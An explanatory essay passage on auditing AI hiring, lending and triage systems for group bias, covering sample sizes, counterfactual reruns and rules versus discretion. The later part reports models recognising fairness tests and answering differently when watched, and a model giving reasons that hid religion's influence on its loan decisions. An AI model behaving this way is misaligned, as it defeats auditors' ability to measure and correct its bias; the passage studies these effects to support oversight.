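Supervisors can find some faults without deciding whether any single decision was right. Suppose a hiring system screens 5,000 applicants from each of two groups with similar qualifications. It shortlists 60 per cent of the first group and 56 per cent of the second. At the first group's rate, 200 more people from the second group would have made the shortlist.

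| Applicants compared | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | ±19 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | ±6 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | ±2 points |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap across 10,000 decisions, but an auditor who saw only 100 couldn't distinguish it from no gap at all. An auditor can learn even less from a single file. The system rejected 2,200 people from the second group and would have rejected 2,000 at the first group's rate, so even an auditor who knew about the disparity could say only that it caused about one in 11 of those rejections, without knowing which. Each of the 2,200 files might contain a sensible reason for rejection.

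A gap between groups may reflect differences that matter for the job, so it doesn't prove unfair treatment. An auditor can limit the comparison to applicants with similar experience, but somebody must decide which differences are legitimate. Missing results also limit comparisons. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can compare approval rates directly. To check whether applicants who would have repaid had the same chance of a loan in each group, the lender needs repayment results, which it doesn't have for the people it refused.

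Often nobody compares an AI tool's results between social groups. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of AI triage in real clinics, found only four suitable studies. None compared accuracy or safety between these groups, although two had collected enough data to do so.

### Rerunning a case with one fact changed

Rerunning a decision with one fact about a person changed can show how that fact affects the outcome. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave AI models pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 loans. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision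 changed. In one pair, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one response and said creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. Someone who read only one of these responses would probably have found it reasonable.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar effect when patients mentioned somebody else's opinion of their symptoms, such as a friend's view that they were nothing serious. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 replies when the patient included such a remark and in eight of 240 when the patient did not. Thirty of the 32 shifted answers were still within the range the physicians had accepted. A reviewer checking those answers one by one could therefore have approved nearly all of them without noticing that the remarks influenced the system.

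The same study was too small to show whether race affected ChatGPT Health's recommendations. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. The data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about eight percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. The results are therefore not evidence of equal treatment, and the uncertainty is a reason to run more tests.

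Group averages can also hide decisions that depend on an applicant's name. If changing the names turns 250 rejections into acceptances and 250 acceptances into rejections, the totals stay the same, but 500 people's results depended on a name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in nearly a million AI-written summaries of invented résumés. When other AI models scored applicants from the one evaluative sentence in each summary, the scores showed little or no consistent advantage for any group. But at moderate pass marks, the two names being compared received different decisions in about 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons.

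Among the cases where a new name changed the tone of the evaluative sentence most, 72 to 88 per cent also changed markedly when the researchers reran them with the same name. An employer could therefore run each application twice and send those with inconsistent results to a person, without knowing any applicant's race or sex. The study used older models and no human recruiters, so the employer would have to measure the rates for its own system.

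The AI system may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five current models, changing only applicants' names. When a model had to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, it always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how they treat race. To get useful rankings, the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality.

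Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable difference between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons. When they planted artificial disparities to check their method, it detected large ones well but small ones less reliably. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference they measured. Their results may differ from the religion result because the models were newer, or because these tests used only names and mostly switched off the models' reasoning. They conclude that testing a system in one format doesn't certify it for others.

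### Whether auditable decisions are worse

Supervisors could avoid much of this difficulty by giving AI systems less discretion, but decisions that are easier to check can also be worse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Anthropic accepts that rules make conduct "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and keeps some for especially dangerous behaviour, but argues that they can work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. According to The Decoder, its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions, which might teach the model to care more about ticking boxes than about helping. This is a developer's argument about its own product rather than a measured result.

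The objection is strongest when auditors check only whether the system followed the rule. Suppose an agent with wide discretion makes 40 bad decisions in 1,000, and reviewers who read all of them recognise and correct eight, leaving 32. Under a strict rule, the agent makes 60 bad decisions. It misapplies the rule in ten of them and follows a rule that doesn't suit the case in the other 50. Reviewers correct all ten misapplications and report full compliance, but the other 50 bad decisions remain.

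The rule would be better if it produced fewer than 32 unsuitable decisions, or if supervisors heard about them and changed the rule. A bad rule fails the same way each time, so complaints and results can reveal the problem. Rules therefore suit benefit payments, where officials can foresee most cases and claimants need to know what they will receive. They suit personal advice much less well, except for a few limits such as never encouraging self-harm.

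When a decision has more than one acceptable answer, supervisors can set the acceptable range and let the system choose within it. The physicians in the ChatGPT Health study did this by accepting two levels of urgency in borderline cases. The system chose the less urgent level in 60.8 per cent of its replies, and in 72.7 per cent when the choice was between seeing a doctor within two days and going to an emergency department. A health service could use those figures to decide that it wanted a more cautious system, without having to prove any single answer wrong.
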